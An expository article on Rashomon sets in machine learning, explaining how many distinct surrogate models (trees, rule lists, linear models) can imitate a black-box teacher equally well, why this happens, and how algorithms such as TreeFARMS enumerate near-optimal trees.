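# Rashomon sets and the non-uniqueness of equally faithful surrogate explanations

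## What is a surrogate explanation, and what is a Rashomon set?

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that imitates a complicated one closely enough that people can read the simple model instead. The complicated model, called the teacher, is typically a neural network or a large collection of decision trees that vote. A neural network computes its output using a few hundred to many billions of numerical weights, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why a loan application failed or a scan looked suspicious. A doctor or loan officer could, however, check a decision tree of seven yes-or-no questions that gave the network's answer on nearly every input.

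But several quite different trees may pass that test. A Rashomon set is the collection of all simple models that imitate the network about as well as the best one does, and its members may give different accounts of what the network relies on.

Surrogate explanations are older than the current wave of AI. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, argued that what a network has learned is usually incomprehensible to humans, and introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree from the outputs. TREPAN never looks at the weights. As *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes it, the algorithm can only present an input and observe the output. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used similar trees to find faults. Because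 such a tree describes the whole model rather than one prediction at a time, a data scientist can look for places where the model relies on a correlation as if it were causal. The insights they report include one such issue, which a physician validated.

### Fitting a surrogate, step by step

The procedure is called distillation. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) describe it in general form in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*. They tested it on data that included records of 961 breast lesions, using a random forest (many decision trees voting) as the teacher.

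The analyst first picks a class of simple models. Zhou and colleagues allowed trees at most three questions deep and rule lists at most three rules long. The cap keeps the models readable, since a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to read than the forest.

Next, the analyst needs inputs, and there are often too few real records. The diabetes data that Bastani and colleagues used had 404 training patients and 384 features, so after a few splits in a tree, hardly any patients remain to guide the next one. Analysts therefore generate new inputs, called pseudo-data. Zhou and colleagues took the lesion records, coded as yes-or-no features, and changed entries at random with probability 0.1. Bastani and colleagues fitted a probability distribution (a mixture of Gaussians) to the real inputs and drew new patients from it, concentrating on those who would reach the branch under construction.

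The analyst then runs the teacher on every generated input and records its output as the label. From here on the true outcomes (whether the lesion was in fact malignant) play no part. If $g$ is the teacher, $s$ a candidate surrogate and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the pseudo-data, fitting means looking for the $s$ with the smallest average loss

$$\hat L(s,g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(s(x_i),g(x_i)\big),$$

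where $\ell$ scores the mismatch on one input, for instance as a squared difference. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, gives the more general objective $L(s,g)+\lambda R(s)$, in which $R$ measures how complicated the surrogate is and $\lambda$ sets the price of complication.

Then the analyst measures fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the teacher's on a stated distribution of inputs, preferably with inputs not used to fit the surrogate. If the teacher gives yes-or-no answers, fidelity can be measured by the share of inputs on which the two agree. If it gives numbers, fidelity can be measured by the mean squared difference between their outputs, or by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the teacher's output that the surrogate reproduces.

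Fidelity, a surrogate's agreement with the model it explains, is easy to confuse with accuracy, its agreement with the truth. On a small prostate cancer data set, Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network that scored 0.723 against the true diagnoses on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The tree they extracted from it scored 0.842 against the network's answers, including its errors. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found regression surrogates that had high fidelity but lost the network's predictive advantage over simpler models; several did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. This is not a defect if the purpose is to explain the network, but it means that high fidelity does not guarantee accurate predictions of real outcomes.

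Finally, someone reads the surrogate and draws conclusions about how the teacher works. Bastani and colleagues justify this step by saying that as long as the tree approximates the black box well, it "mirrors the computation" of the black box. The conclusions depend on this inference, but fidelity measures only how closely the outputs match, not how the teacher produces them.

### The kinds of surrogate

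A decision tree applies a series of tests to each input (such as "is the patient over 60?") until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Zhou and colleagues count two trees as the same explanation if they test the same features at the same positions, even when the cut-off values differ. A group of surrogates that match in this way is a structure class, which is the right unit when we care about what a reader would take away.

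A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order. In one that Zhou and colleagues print for the lesion data, if the lesion has an ill-defined margin and the patient is at least 60, the risk of malignancy is 90.20%. Otherwise, if the shape is irregular, the risk is 82.46%. Otherwise, if the margin is spiculated (spiky), it is 44.83%. For all other lesions, it is 5.74%. The order matters because the 44.83% applies only to lesions that met neither earlier condition.

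A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An additive model also adds up one contribution per input, but each contribution can follow a curve. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, illustrates the difference using age in a model of reoffending. In a linear model, the score must change by the same amount with every year of age, whereas an additive model can let the risk fall and then level off, which is the shape she would want.

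Research on the insides of neural networks uses two further kinds. A sparse autoencoder imitates a network's internal activity rather than its final output. It takes the list of numbers $a$ that some layer produces and approximates it as

$$a\approx b+\sum_i c_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are learned directions, called features, and nearly all of the coefficients $c_i$ are zero for any given input. Researchers then try to attach a meaning to each feature by looking at the inputs that switch it on. A circuit is a part of the network's own computational graph, a small set of components and the connections between them, which is said to produce some behaviour by itself. To test one, researchers disable the rest of the network, often by replacing the other components' outputs with averages, and check whether the behaviour survives. Nobody trains a circuit as a separate model,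 but it does the same job as a distilled tree: people study the small thing and draw conclusions about the large one.

### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give conflicting accounts of one violent incident. Breiman (2001) brought it into statistics in *Statistical Modeling*. He wrote that the witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories, and he saw the same thing in data analysis, where there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate.

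Breiman's main example uses only linear regression, where the aim is to find the best equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have a squared error within 1% of the lowest. He showed three such equations. Only $x_8$ appears in more than one, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. A reader of the first equation would put most of the weight on $x_{12}$, which is missing from the other two. Breiman also saw the effect in more flexible models. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights on simple three-dimensional data, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

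Breiman was arguing against a habit of his fellow statisticians, who would assume a form for the process behind the data, fit it, check the fit and then report conclusions about nature. He asked readers to imagine two statisticians who do this with different models on the same data. Both models pass the standard checks, but they lead to different conclusions. Breiman wrote that such conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". Distillation has the same problem, with the surrogate in place of the model and the teacher in place of nature.

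Rudin, writing 24 years later, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same fact. If a problem has many good models, some of them are probably simple, so an analyst often need not give up accuracy to get a model that people can read. Breiman thought accuracy and readability were in conflict. Programs can now list every good sparse decision tree for some data sets, which Rudin calls practically impossible on a 1984 computer. For surrogates, having many good models makes it likely that a readable one exists, but also likely that others are about as faithful.

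### The definition

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea a formal shape. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models fixed in advance, $Z$ a random record consisting of inputs and an outcome, $L$ a loss, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model that serves as benchmark, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is. The Rashomon set is

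$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E\,L(f,Z)\le \mathbb E\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z)+\epsilon\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ stands for the population average, which is unobserved, so Fisher and colleagues also define an empirical version that uses the sample average. They defined the set to find the lowest and highest reliance on a given variable among all good models, a range they call model class reliance. Other definitions, such as the one in *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026), compare models with the best one in the class instead of an outside benchmark.

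For surrogates the outcome in the record gives way to the teacher's output. With a class $\mathcal S$ of surrogates, a teacher $g$ and a distribution $P$ over inputs,

$$\mathcal R_{\mathcal S}(\epsilon)=\Big\{s\in\mathcal S:\ \mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,\ell(s(x),g(x))\le \min_{s'\in\mathcal S}\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,\ell(s'(x),g(x))+\epsilon\Big\}.$$

The class, the loss, the distribution and $\epsilon$ are all the analyst's choices.

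Enlarging the model class can remove members from the Rashomon set, because it can lower the minimum loss. Suppose the best tree of depth three has a loss of 0.10 and the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.01, so the set contains every depth-three tree with a loss of up to 0.11. If allowing a fourth level lowers the best loss to 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.06 and all of those trees are excluded, although neither they nor the teacher has changed.

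The loss determines which mismatches between the surrogate and the teacher count. A teacher that gives one applicant a 51% chance of repaying and another 99% may approve both. A surrogate scored only on the decisions can treat the two alike without penalty, while one scored on the probabilities is penalized for doing so.

Mismatches count toward the loss only on inputs that $P$ can produce, so two surrogates can have the same loss under $P$ and behave very differently elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues mention the option of drawing each feature separately, ignoring the dependence between features. This is convenient, but it produces combinations that no real case would show, and the surrogate must then match the teacher on those too.

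The tolerance $\epsilon$ sets how much worse than the best a surrogate can be and still count as equally good. At $\epsilon=0$, only exact ties remain, and no theorem determines which larger value is right.

The definition above uses an additive tolerance, so a member's loss may exceed the best loss by at most a fixed amount. A multiplicative tolerance instead allows a loss of up to $(1+\epsilon)$ times the best. Breiman's "within 1.0%" and *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) both use this kind. If the best loss is 0.20, an additive tolerance of 0.01 and a multiplicative tolerance of 5% both set the limit at 0.21. If the best loss is 0.002, the additive limit is 0.012, six times the best, while the multiplicative limit is 0.0021. The difference matters more for surrogates than for ordinary prediction because a good surrogate's loss can come close to zero. When the best loss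 is zero, the multiplicative set contains only surrogates that match the model perfectly, whatever the value of $\epsilon$.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, consider a single loss too narrow a measure and let the analyst choose several metrics, each with its own threshold. For a surrogate, that could mean requiring high agreement both overall and on borderline cases. However, they compare models in pairs, so model A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart. Measuring every model against one fixed minimum avoids this problem.

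### A teacher is not a data set

The two formulas look almost the same but apply to different situations, so what is known about the first may not hold for the second.

Data are noisy: two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so even a perfect model makes errors. Data are also finite, and models that could be told apart on a million cases may be indistinguishable on 961. A teacher has neither limitation. It gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input (a network that picks its output at random still computes fixed probabilities, which a surrogate can imitate), and it can label as many inputs as the analyst is able to run, including inputs that have never occurred. Zhou and colleagues therefore separate two sources of variation in a distilled explanation. The first is random variation in the pseudo-sample, which more queries reduce. The second is uncertainty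 in the teacher, which might have been different if it had been trained on different data. For someone who wants to explain this particular teacher, the second is arguably not an error.

Even without noise, many surrogates may be about equally faithful, because a surrogate is by design too simple to match its teacher exactly. A tree of depth three, for example, has at most eight leaves, so it can give at most eight different answers. The Rashomon effect may still be weaker without noise, though. Rudin attributes it largely to noise and says that it may not exist to the same extent otherwise, and Parikh writes that the set tends to shrink when a complex function generates the labels deterministically. Exact imitation is sometimes possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes "born-again trees", an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that turns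 a whole forest into a single tree of the smallest possible size with identical predictions on every input. Finding that tree is computationally hard (NP-hard), and it may still be large.

The other difference is in what is being studied. Breiman drew the process that generates a data set as a closed box. The teacher's owner can inspect every weight, and the only obstacle is that people can't interpret them. So when two surrogates disagree about whether a network uses some input, experiments on the network can in principle provide evidence, whereas nobody could run such experiments on, say, the causes of crime. COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is an intermediate case. Fisher and colleagues could not query it, so they fitted flexible models to the scores in a public data set from Broward County, Florida, and had to treat a man-made formula much as Breiman's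 statisticians treated nature.

The last step of distillation remains ambiguous. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of surrogates for computer simulations, warns that equally accurate surrogates can yield "entirely conflicting feature attributions" for the same system. Suppose two small trees each agree with a lending network on 95% of applicants. The first splits on income at the top, while the second splits on postcode and never uses income. An analyst who had fitted only the first would report that the network uses income, and an analyst who had fitted only the second would report that it uses postcode. Both would cite the same fidelity score, so the score can't show which report, if either, describes the network correctly.

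## Why can very different surrogates match one network equally well?

Two decision trees may each agree with a lending network on 95% of applicants because the analyst has queried the network too few times to tell them apart. Or income and postcode may be correlated among the applicants, so that splitting on either gives similar predictions. Or perhaps no tree of that size can match the network more closely, and several different trees match it equally well. More queries of the same kind will separate the trees only in the first case.

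Parikh sorts causes like these into three groups. Statistical multiplicity comes from small samples and noisy outcomes. Structural multiplicity comes from the problem itself, such as a loss with several separate minima or unrecorded variables. Procedural multiplicity comes from the analyst's choices, such as an algorithm that stops short of the best model or a model class that excludes the true one. He expects the statistical kind to fade as data accumulate and the structural kind to persist, while better algorithms or broader classes could in principle reduce the procedural kind. Parikh mostly has models of real-world data in mind. All three kinds of multiplicity are different when a surrogate is fitted to a teacher that answers every query and always gives the same answer to the same query.

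### Noise and small samples

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) added noise to 12 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes by randomly flipping up to a quarter of the outcomes. They then used a program to list the near-optimal sparse trees of depth four, and repeated the flips 25 times at each noise level. On average, the number of near-optimal trees rose with the noise. The average disagreement between the trees' predictions also rose on most of the data sets.

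This may look odd, since random flips hurt every tree. But they hurt the good trees more. If each outcome flips with probability $\rho$, a tree that had error $e$ on the clean outcomes has an expected error of

$$\rho+(1-2\rho)\,e$$

on the noisy ones. At $\rho=0.25$ every gap between two trees halves. A tree that was two percentage points worse than the best is now one point worse, and a one-point tolerance lets it in.

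Semenova and colleagues also describe an indirect effect of noise, through the analyst's choice of model class. Noise makes complex models overfit, so analysts switch to simpler classes, where a larger fraction of the models is near-optimal. They observed this larger fraction on 19 data sets, though the number of near-optimal models need not be larger. With surrogates, the analyst chooses a simpler class even without noise, because the model has to be one that people can read.

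A teacher's labels contain no noise to shrink the gaps between surrogates, which helps explain the smaller sets that Rudin and Parikh expect. The evidence that noise has this effect comes from models fitted to data. For example, the 2025 paper *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* cites the finding that more label noise at a fixed sample size enlarges the set, and uses it to argue for keeping many models while choosing which records to label next.

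Sample size matters because two surrogates with different true fidelity can look equally good on a few hundred inputs. A bound in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows how quickly this problem recedes. Take one model, chosen in advance, that stays under some loss limit on $n$ random records. The bound gives a probability of at least

$$1-e^{-2n(t/b)^2}$$

that its population loss stays under that limit plus $t$, where $b$ is the largest possible loss on one record. Suppose the loss is the share of mismatches, so $b=1$, and $t$ is one percentage point. With 961 records, the size of the breast lesion data, the guaranteed probability is only about 17%. With 100,000 queries the chance of failure is about two in a billion. An analyst with a teacher can usually afford that many.

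As data grow, the sample version of the set approaches the population version, not a single model. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a surrogate that is truly half a point worse than the best remains a member after a billion queries. According to *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), the set converges to one model only if the tolerance is zero and the class contains the function that generated the labels.

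The set as a whole is also fairly robust to changes in the data. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, report that a set computed once for models fitted to data remains valid under small shifts in distribution. For mismatch rates, this is because replacing $K$ of $n$ records changes both a model's error and the best error by at most $K/n$. Widening the tolerance by $2K/n$ therefore keeps every member in the set.

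*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) contains a formula in which the Rashomon set grows exponentially with the number of records $N$, but this growth doesn't show that the data support more explanations. The formula counts the different lists of predictions that near-optimal models can give for those records, and more records mean more places where two models can differ. The count approaches $B^N$, where the base $B$ rises with the tolerance and is at most 2. If $B$ were 1.1, there would be about 14,000 lists for 100 records and 190 million for 200.

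### Inputs that move together

Correlated inputs can also leave many surrogates nearly tied, even when the analyst knows the teacher's formula. Parikh gives an example for ordinary data, and in the surrogate version every number can be worked out by hand.

Let the teacher add two inputs, $g(x)=x_1+x_2$. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99, as it might be for one person's weight on two successive days. The surrogate is $s(x)=a x_1+b x_2$, so its mismatch on one input is

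$$s(x)-g(x)=(a-1)x_1+(b-1)x_2.$$

Squaring this and averaging, with $\mathbb E[x_1^2]=\mathbb E[x_2^2]=1$ and $\mathbb E[x_1x_2]=0.99$, gives the loss

$$L(a,b)=(a-1)^2+(b-1)^2+2(0.99)(a-1)(b-1).$$

The teacher's own variance is $1+1+2(0.99)=3.98$, so the surrogate explains a share $1-L/3.98$ of it.

| Surrogate $(a,b)$ | Loss | Teacher's variance explained | Output at $x_1=1,\ x_2=-1$ (teacher: 0) |
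|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0.02 | 99.5% | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 0.02 | 99.5% | −2 |
| (3, −1) | 0.08 | 98.0% | 4 |

Most analysts would be very satisfied with a fidelity of 98%. Someone reading the second surrogate would conclude that the teacher ignores $x_2$, and someone reading the last would conclude that raising $x_2$ lowers the teacher's output, when it actually raises it.

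The best surrogate is nevertheless unique. The loss can be rearranged as

$$L(a,b)=0.995\,(a+b-2)^2+0.005\,(a-b)^2,$$

which is zero only when $a+b=2$ and $a=b$, that is, at (1, 1). Because the labels have no noise, two queries at inputs that aren't multiples of each other are enough to solve for both weights exactly. (With noisy outcomes, as Parikh notes, small changes in the data can swing the estimated weights dramatically.) So neither noise nor a shortage of queries explains why (3, −1) is acceptable. It is acceptable because the analyst accepts a loss of 0.08.

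In the rearranged formula, an error in the sum of the weights adds 199 times as much to the loss as an equal error in their difference. At a tolerance of 0.08, each weight can lie anywhere between about −1 and 3, but their sum must stay between 1.72 and 2.28. The good surrogates therefore agree closely on the joint effect of the two inputs but hardly at all on how to divide it between them.

On a plot of $a$ against $b$, this set is a long, thin ellipse. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* proves that sets defined by squared error are always ellipsoids for linear models, and *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) extends the result to additive models built from fixed curves. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, show that for linear models the set depends only on how the inputs and the outcome vary together. They point out that when two inputs are highly correlated, one may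 matter only in the good models where the other does not. Their tolerance is multiplicative, so in this example, where the best loss is zero, the set would contain only (1, 1).

If the correlation were exactly 1, as it is between age in years and age in days, the term with $a-b$ would disappear and every pair of weights that adds up to 2 would have zero loss. No input drawn from that distribution could distinguish these surrogates, so the multiplicity would be structural in Parikh's sense, although on such inputs they are all the same function written with different weights.

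An analyst with a teacher can tell these surrogates apart by choosing new inputs, an option that someone studying, say, patients often lacks. If the analyst draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently, the cross term vanishes and the teacher's variance becomes 2. The surrogate (2, 0) then has a loss of 2, so it explains none of that variance, and (3, −1) has a loss of 8, far worse than always predicting zero. The drawback, again, is that the inputs are unrealistic. When $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, the difference between them is 14 standard deviations from its mean under the original distribution.

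### Hidden inputs and random starts

Parikh's main example of structural multiplicity is an unrecorded variable. If an unmeasured trait affects both who receives a treatment and who recovers, even an infinite number of patient records may leave a range of possible treatment effects. Economists call this partial identification, and Parikh treats it as a Rashomon set that has more than one member even at zero tolerance. Someone with full access to a teacher rarely faces this problem, because all of the teacher's inputs are known. But it can arise when the analyst has only a table of past scores, as with COMPAS, or leaves some inputs out of the surrogate to keep it short.

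The other structural cause is the shape of the loss. For a linear surrogate fitted by squared error, the loss is convex, so any sound method finds the minimum. A sparse autoencoder's loss has many minima, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts. Some of these minima are equivalent, since reordering the $k$ units in one layer of a neural network yields $k!$ sets of weights that compute the same function. More data won't merge minima that are not equivalent.

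In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) fitted neural networks to five labelled data sets, so their evidence is about fitting data, not imitating a teacher model. For each setting, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training records, or only in dropout, which switches off random units during training. In a fourth group, all three varied.

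The size of a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much its members differ. On the three tabular data sets, varying the starting weights usually produced the fewest near-optimal networks, because their accuracy was more spread out, but these networks differed the most in their predictions and in which inputs ranked as most relevant. Varying the record order or dropout gave larger sets whose members were more alike. Varying everything gave results much like varying the starting weights alone, which suggests that the starting weights have the most influence.

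The pattern was weaker on images. In some settings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, about half of the test images received different labels from at least two near-optimal networks. On Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing, the share was typically below 20%. The image experiments also used a different type of network, so Apicella and colleagues can't say whether the data or the architecture weakened the pattern. The 100 training runs also reveal only the members of the Rashomon set that this kind of training reaches.

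More data can also help. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Poiret and colleagues in which explanations within a Rashomon set became more stable as the training set grew. That study also concerns models trained on data rather than on another network's outputs, but random starts matter for any surrogate trained in the same way. Deterministic methods avoid random starts but may still miss the best model.

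### A surrogate too simple for its teacher

The last cause, the limit on the surrogate's complexity, is the hardest to remove in distillation because the analyst imposes it on purpose. Suppose the teacher outputs 1 when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, on inputs distributed uniformly over the unit square. Its decision boundary is the diagonal from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. The surrogate is limited to a single split on one input.

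If the question is whether $x_1$ exceeds $t$, and the surrogate answers 1 when it does, the mistakes form two triangles. To the left of the split the surrogate wrongly answers 0 on an area of $t^2/2$. To the right it wrongly answers 1 on an area of $(1-t)^2/2$. The total,

$$\tfrac12 t^2+\tfrac12(1-t)^2,$$

is smallest at $t=0.5$, where it equals 0.25. So the best split on $x_1$ agrees with the teacher 75% of the time. The teacher treats the two inputs identically, so the best split on $x_2$ is also at 0.5 and also agrees 75% of the time.

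This tie is exact, even with no noise, unlimited queries and a tolerance of zero. In any batch of pseudo-data, one split will probably come out slightly ahead, but each is equally likely to do so, whether the batch has a hundred queries or a million. Two readers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same teacher, one that it decides by $x_1$ and the other that it decides by $x_2$.

The two surrogates also contradict each other on half of all inputs, which is the most possible when two yes-or-no surrogates are each wrong about the teacher on a quarter of the inputs. Two surrogates with 99% fidelity can disagree on at most 2%. Semenova and colleagues prove a related upper limit on the average disagreement within a Rashomon set, which also rises with the error of the best model. They were considering noisy outcomes, but their proof doesn't depend on where the labels came from,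 so a surrogate that is too simple for its teacher allows the same kind of disagreement. High fidelity limits how much the surrogates' outputs can differ, but not their explanations. The surrogates (1, 1) and (2, 0) in the earlier example give nearly the same outputs but attribute them to different inputs.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as queries increase, the tree they extract approaches the one that the same split-by-split procedure would build from unlimited data. The proof assumes that no two candidate splits tie exactly, and they call such ties very unlikely in practice. The diagonal teacher violates this assumption at the first split, but it is an artificial case. Real teachers are seldom perfectly symmetric, so Bastani and colleagues are probably right about exact ties. Near-ties are a more practical worry. If one split agreed with the teacher 75.5% of the time and another 75%,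 and the two disagreed on about half of the inputs, it would take about 80,000 queries before the better one was chosen in 98% of fits. That many queries is feasible for one split, but an advantage of half a percentage point is weak grounds for telling people that the network decides by $x_1$.

Deeper trees also tie. Splitting $x_1$ at 0.5, then $x_2$ at 0.75 on the left and 0.25 on the right, raises the agreement to 87.5%. The tree with $x_1$ and $x_2$ swapped also reaches 87.5%, and swapping them leaves the agreement unchanged at every depth.

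Changing the input distribution breaks the tie. If $x_2$ ranges only from 0.25 to 0.75 while $x_1$ still covers the whole interval, the split on $x_1$ agrees with the teacher 87.5% of the time and the split on $x_2$ only 62.5%. This doesn't help much here, because the teacher still gives both inputs equal weight. More generally, Parikh notes that when the true process lies outside the model class, several models may approximate it "equally poorly", and which one counts as best depends on the input distribution and the loss.

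Parikh puts this cause in the procedural group because a broader class of surrogates would remove it. In this example, a surrogate that could use sums would match the teacher perfectly with the single test "is $x_1+x_2$ above 1?" But the analyst would have to know to allow sums, and Parikh notes that analysts typically choose such restrictions without knowing the truth. For a large network, a class broad enough to remove the ties may also produce surrogates too complicated to read, which would no longer explain anything.

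## How many equally good surrogates are there, and how many really differ?

When the diagonal teacher's surrogate may use only one split, exactly two surrogates tie for best, and anyone can find both by hand. Deeper trees leave too many candidates for that. Let $N(d,p)$ be the number of trees at most $d$ questions deep on $p$ yes-or-no inputs, ignoring the labels on the leaves. Such a tree is either a single leaf or a root question, chosen from $p$, with a smaller tree on each side that uses the remaining inputs. So

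$$N(d,p)=1+p\,N(d-1,p-1)^2,\qquad N(0,p)=1.$$

For ten inputs and a depth of four, this gives about $5.6\times10^{13}$ trees. A program that checked a million per second would need about 21 months to check them all.

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives a much larger number for the same case, more than $9.3\times10^{20}$. This is probably an error, because the total is only about $2\times10^{18}$ even if trees with different leaf labels count as different. A later paper from the same research group gives $8.4\times10^{18}$ for *twenty* inputs, which agrees with the formula above. In either case there are too many trees to check them all, and Xin and colleagues contributed a program, TreeFARMS, that finds all the near-optimal trees without doing so.

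### How TreeFARMS lists every near-optimal tree

TreeFARMS scores a tree $t$ by its error plus a charge for each leaf:

$$\text{Obj}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[\hat y_i\neq y_i]+\lambda H_t .$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the tree's prediction for record $i$, $H_t$ is the number of leaves and $\lambda$ is the penalty per leaf. At $\lambda=0.005$, an extra leaf must correct at least half a percent of the records to offset its penalty, or 35 people in the COMPAS data on reoffending (6,907 records).

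The program first calls an existing solver to find the best tree $t^*$. It then sets the threshold

$$\theta=(1+\epsilon)\,\text{Obj}(t^*),$$

and every tree that scores $\theta$ or less belongs to the set. The tolerance is multiplicative and covers the size charge as well as the error, so "within 15% of the best" can be looser than it sounds. Suppose the best tree has five leaves and an error of 30%. Its objective is 0.325, the threshold is about 0.374, and another five-leaf tree gets in with an error of almost 35%.

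The search builds trees from the top down. At any moment a partial tree has some leaves that the program has fixed and others that it may still split. Xin and colleagues compute a lower bound on the objective of anything that could grow from it:

$$b=\text{(errors in the fixed leaves)}+\lambda H_t .$$

The bound $b$ assumes that the unfinished parts of the tree make no mistakes. Further splits can't correct the errors in the fixed leaves, and they can only add to the leaf count. So if $b$ is above $\theta$, the program discards the partial tree and all its descendants. For example, with a threshold of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, a partial tree with four leaves whose fixed leaves get 17% of the records wrong has a bound of 0.17 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.21, so the program discards it and everything below it.

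Two refinements let the program rule out more trees. Some records have identical inputs but different outcomes, and any tree must misclassify the minority among them, so the program adds those unavoidable errors to the bound. It also stops splitting when the bound plus the penalty for one more leaf exceeds the threshold.

What survives may still be too much to write down tree by tree. TreeFARMS therefore stores subtrees once and refers to them many times. It groups together all subtrees that handle the same records with the same objective. Xin and colleagues illustrate this with ten records and a threshold of 0.40, where a root question sends five records each way. On the left there is one subtree with objective 0.30, two with 0.20 and two with 0.10. On the right there is one with 0.20 and two with 0.10. That makes $5\times3=15$ possible trees, but the program only has to add up group totals,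 of which there are six. One sum, $0.30+0.20$, exceeds the threshold. The other five pairings represent 14 trees:

| Total objective | Pairings (left + right) | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.10; 0.10 + 0.20 | 6 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 + 0.10; 0.20 + 0.20 | 4 |

The saving grows with scale because the objective can take only about as many values as there are records, while there may be billions of trees. The program can also store the number of trees in each group. To sample uniformly from a set too big for memory, it draws a random number and follows the counts down to the tree with that number.

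### How large the sets are

Xin and colleagues report how long TreeFARMS ran on each data set and how many trees it found per second. Multiplying the two gives the approximate size of each Rashomon set. The leaf penalty was 0.01 throughout, and the tolerance was 10%, except for the voting records, where it was 15%.

| Data set | Records | Yes-or-no inputs | Seconds | Trees in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
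| Congressional voting | 435 | 32 | 17 | 1 |
| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 17 | 3,842 | 81,000 |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 3 | 265,000 |
| Coffee house coupons | 3,816 | 15 | 82 | 12 million |
| Monk2 | 169 | 11 | 46 | 106 million |
| Expensive restaurant coupons | 1,417 | 15 | 316 | 440 million |

The number of inputs doesn't predict the size of the set. The voting data have the most inputs but only one good tree, while Monk2, an artificial benchmark, has the fewest records and over a hundred million good trees.

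The analyst's settings matter at least as much as the data. With a leaf penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, the COMPAS set grows from about 265,000 trees to about $10^{12}$, so the size of a Rashomon set is nearly meaningless unless the penalty and tolerance are also reported.

Refitting on resampled data, the usual way to look for alternative trees, finds very few of them. In the same three seconds on COMPAS, a random forest produced about 200 trees that belonged to the Rashomon set. On Monk2, a Bayesian tree sampler found 488 distinct trees in the time TreeFARMS took to find all 106 million. Most of the trees these methods produced were not near-optimal.

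### Faster programs and other model classes

TreeFARMS requires its user to choose the tolerance before knowing how many trees it will let in, and if the program runs out of time, there is no guarantee that it has found the best ones. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by producing the trees in order of quality. At each question in a tree, the program keeps a sorted list of solutions for each side. If the left side offers objectives of 0.10 and 0.40 and the right side 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination is 0.20. Moving one step down either list gives 0.42 or 0.50, so 0.42 is next and 0.50 waits in a queue. The program computes further solutions only when it needs them, and a user can stop after, for example, the best hundred trees.

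Arslan and colleagues tested SORTeD on 30 data sets, at depths of three to five and for sets of up to a million trees. It was up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS and used as little as a tenth of the memory. To check whether users need the whole set, they compared the best 100 trees with the best 10,000. The two groups largely agreed on which five inputs mattered most in 26 of 29 data sets, but agreed strongly on the full ranking of inputs in only 17.

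Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gave up guaranteed completeness for speed. TreeFARMS discards a partial tree only when even its best completion would exceed the budget. PRAXIS instead completes each side of a split with a quick heuristic and drops the split if the total is over budget. Suppose the budget is 0.40 and the heuristic finds completions of 0.25 and 0.18. PRAXIS drops the split because they total 0.43, although a slower search might have found 0.22 and 0.17, which total 0.39. When PRAXIS finds a better completion for one side, it goes back and gives the other side more of the budget. It can miss trees that qualify, but every tree it returns is within the budget.

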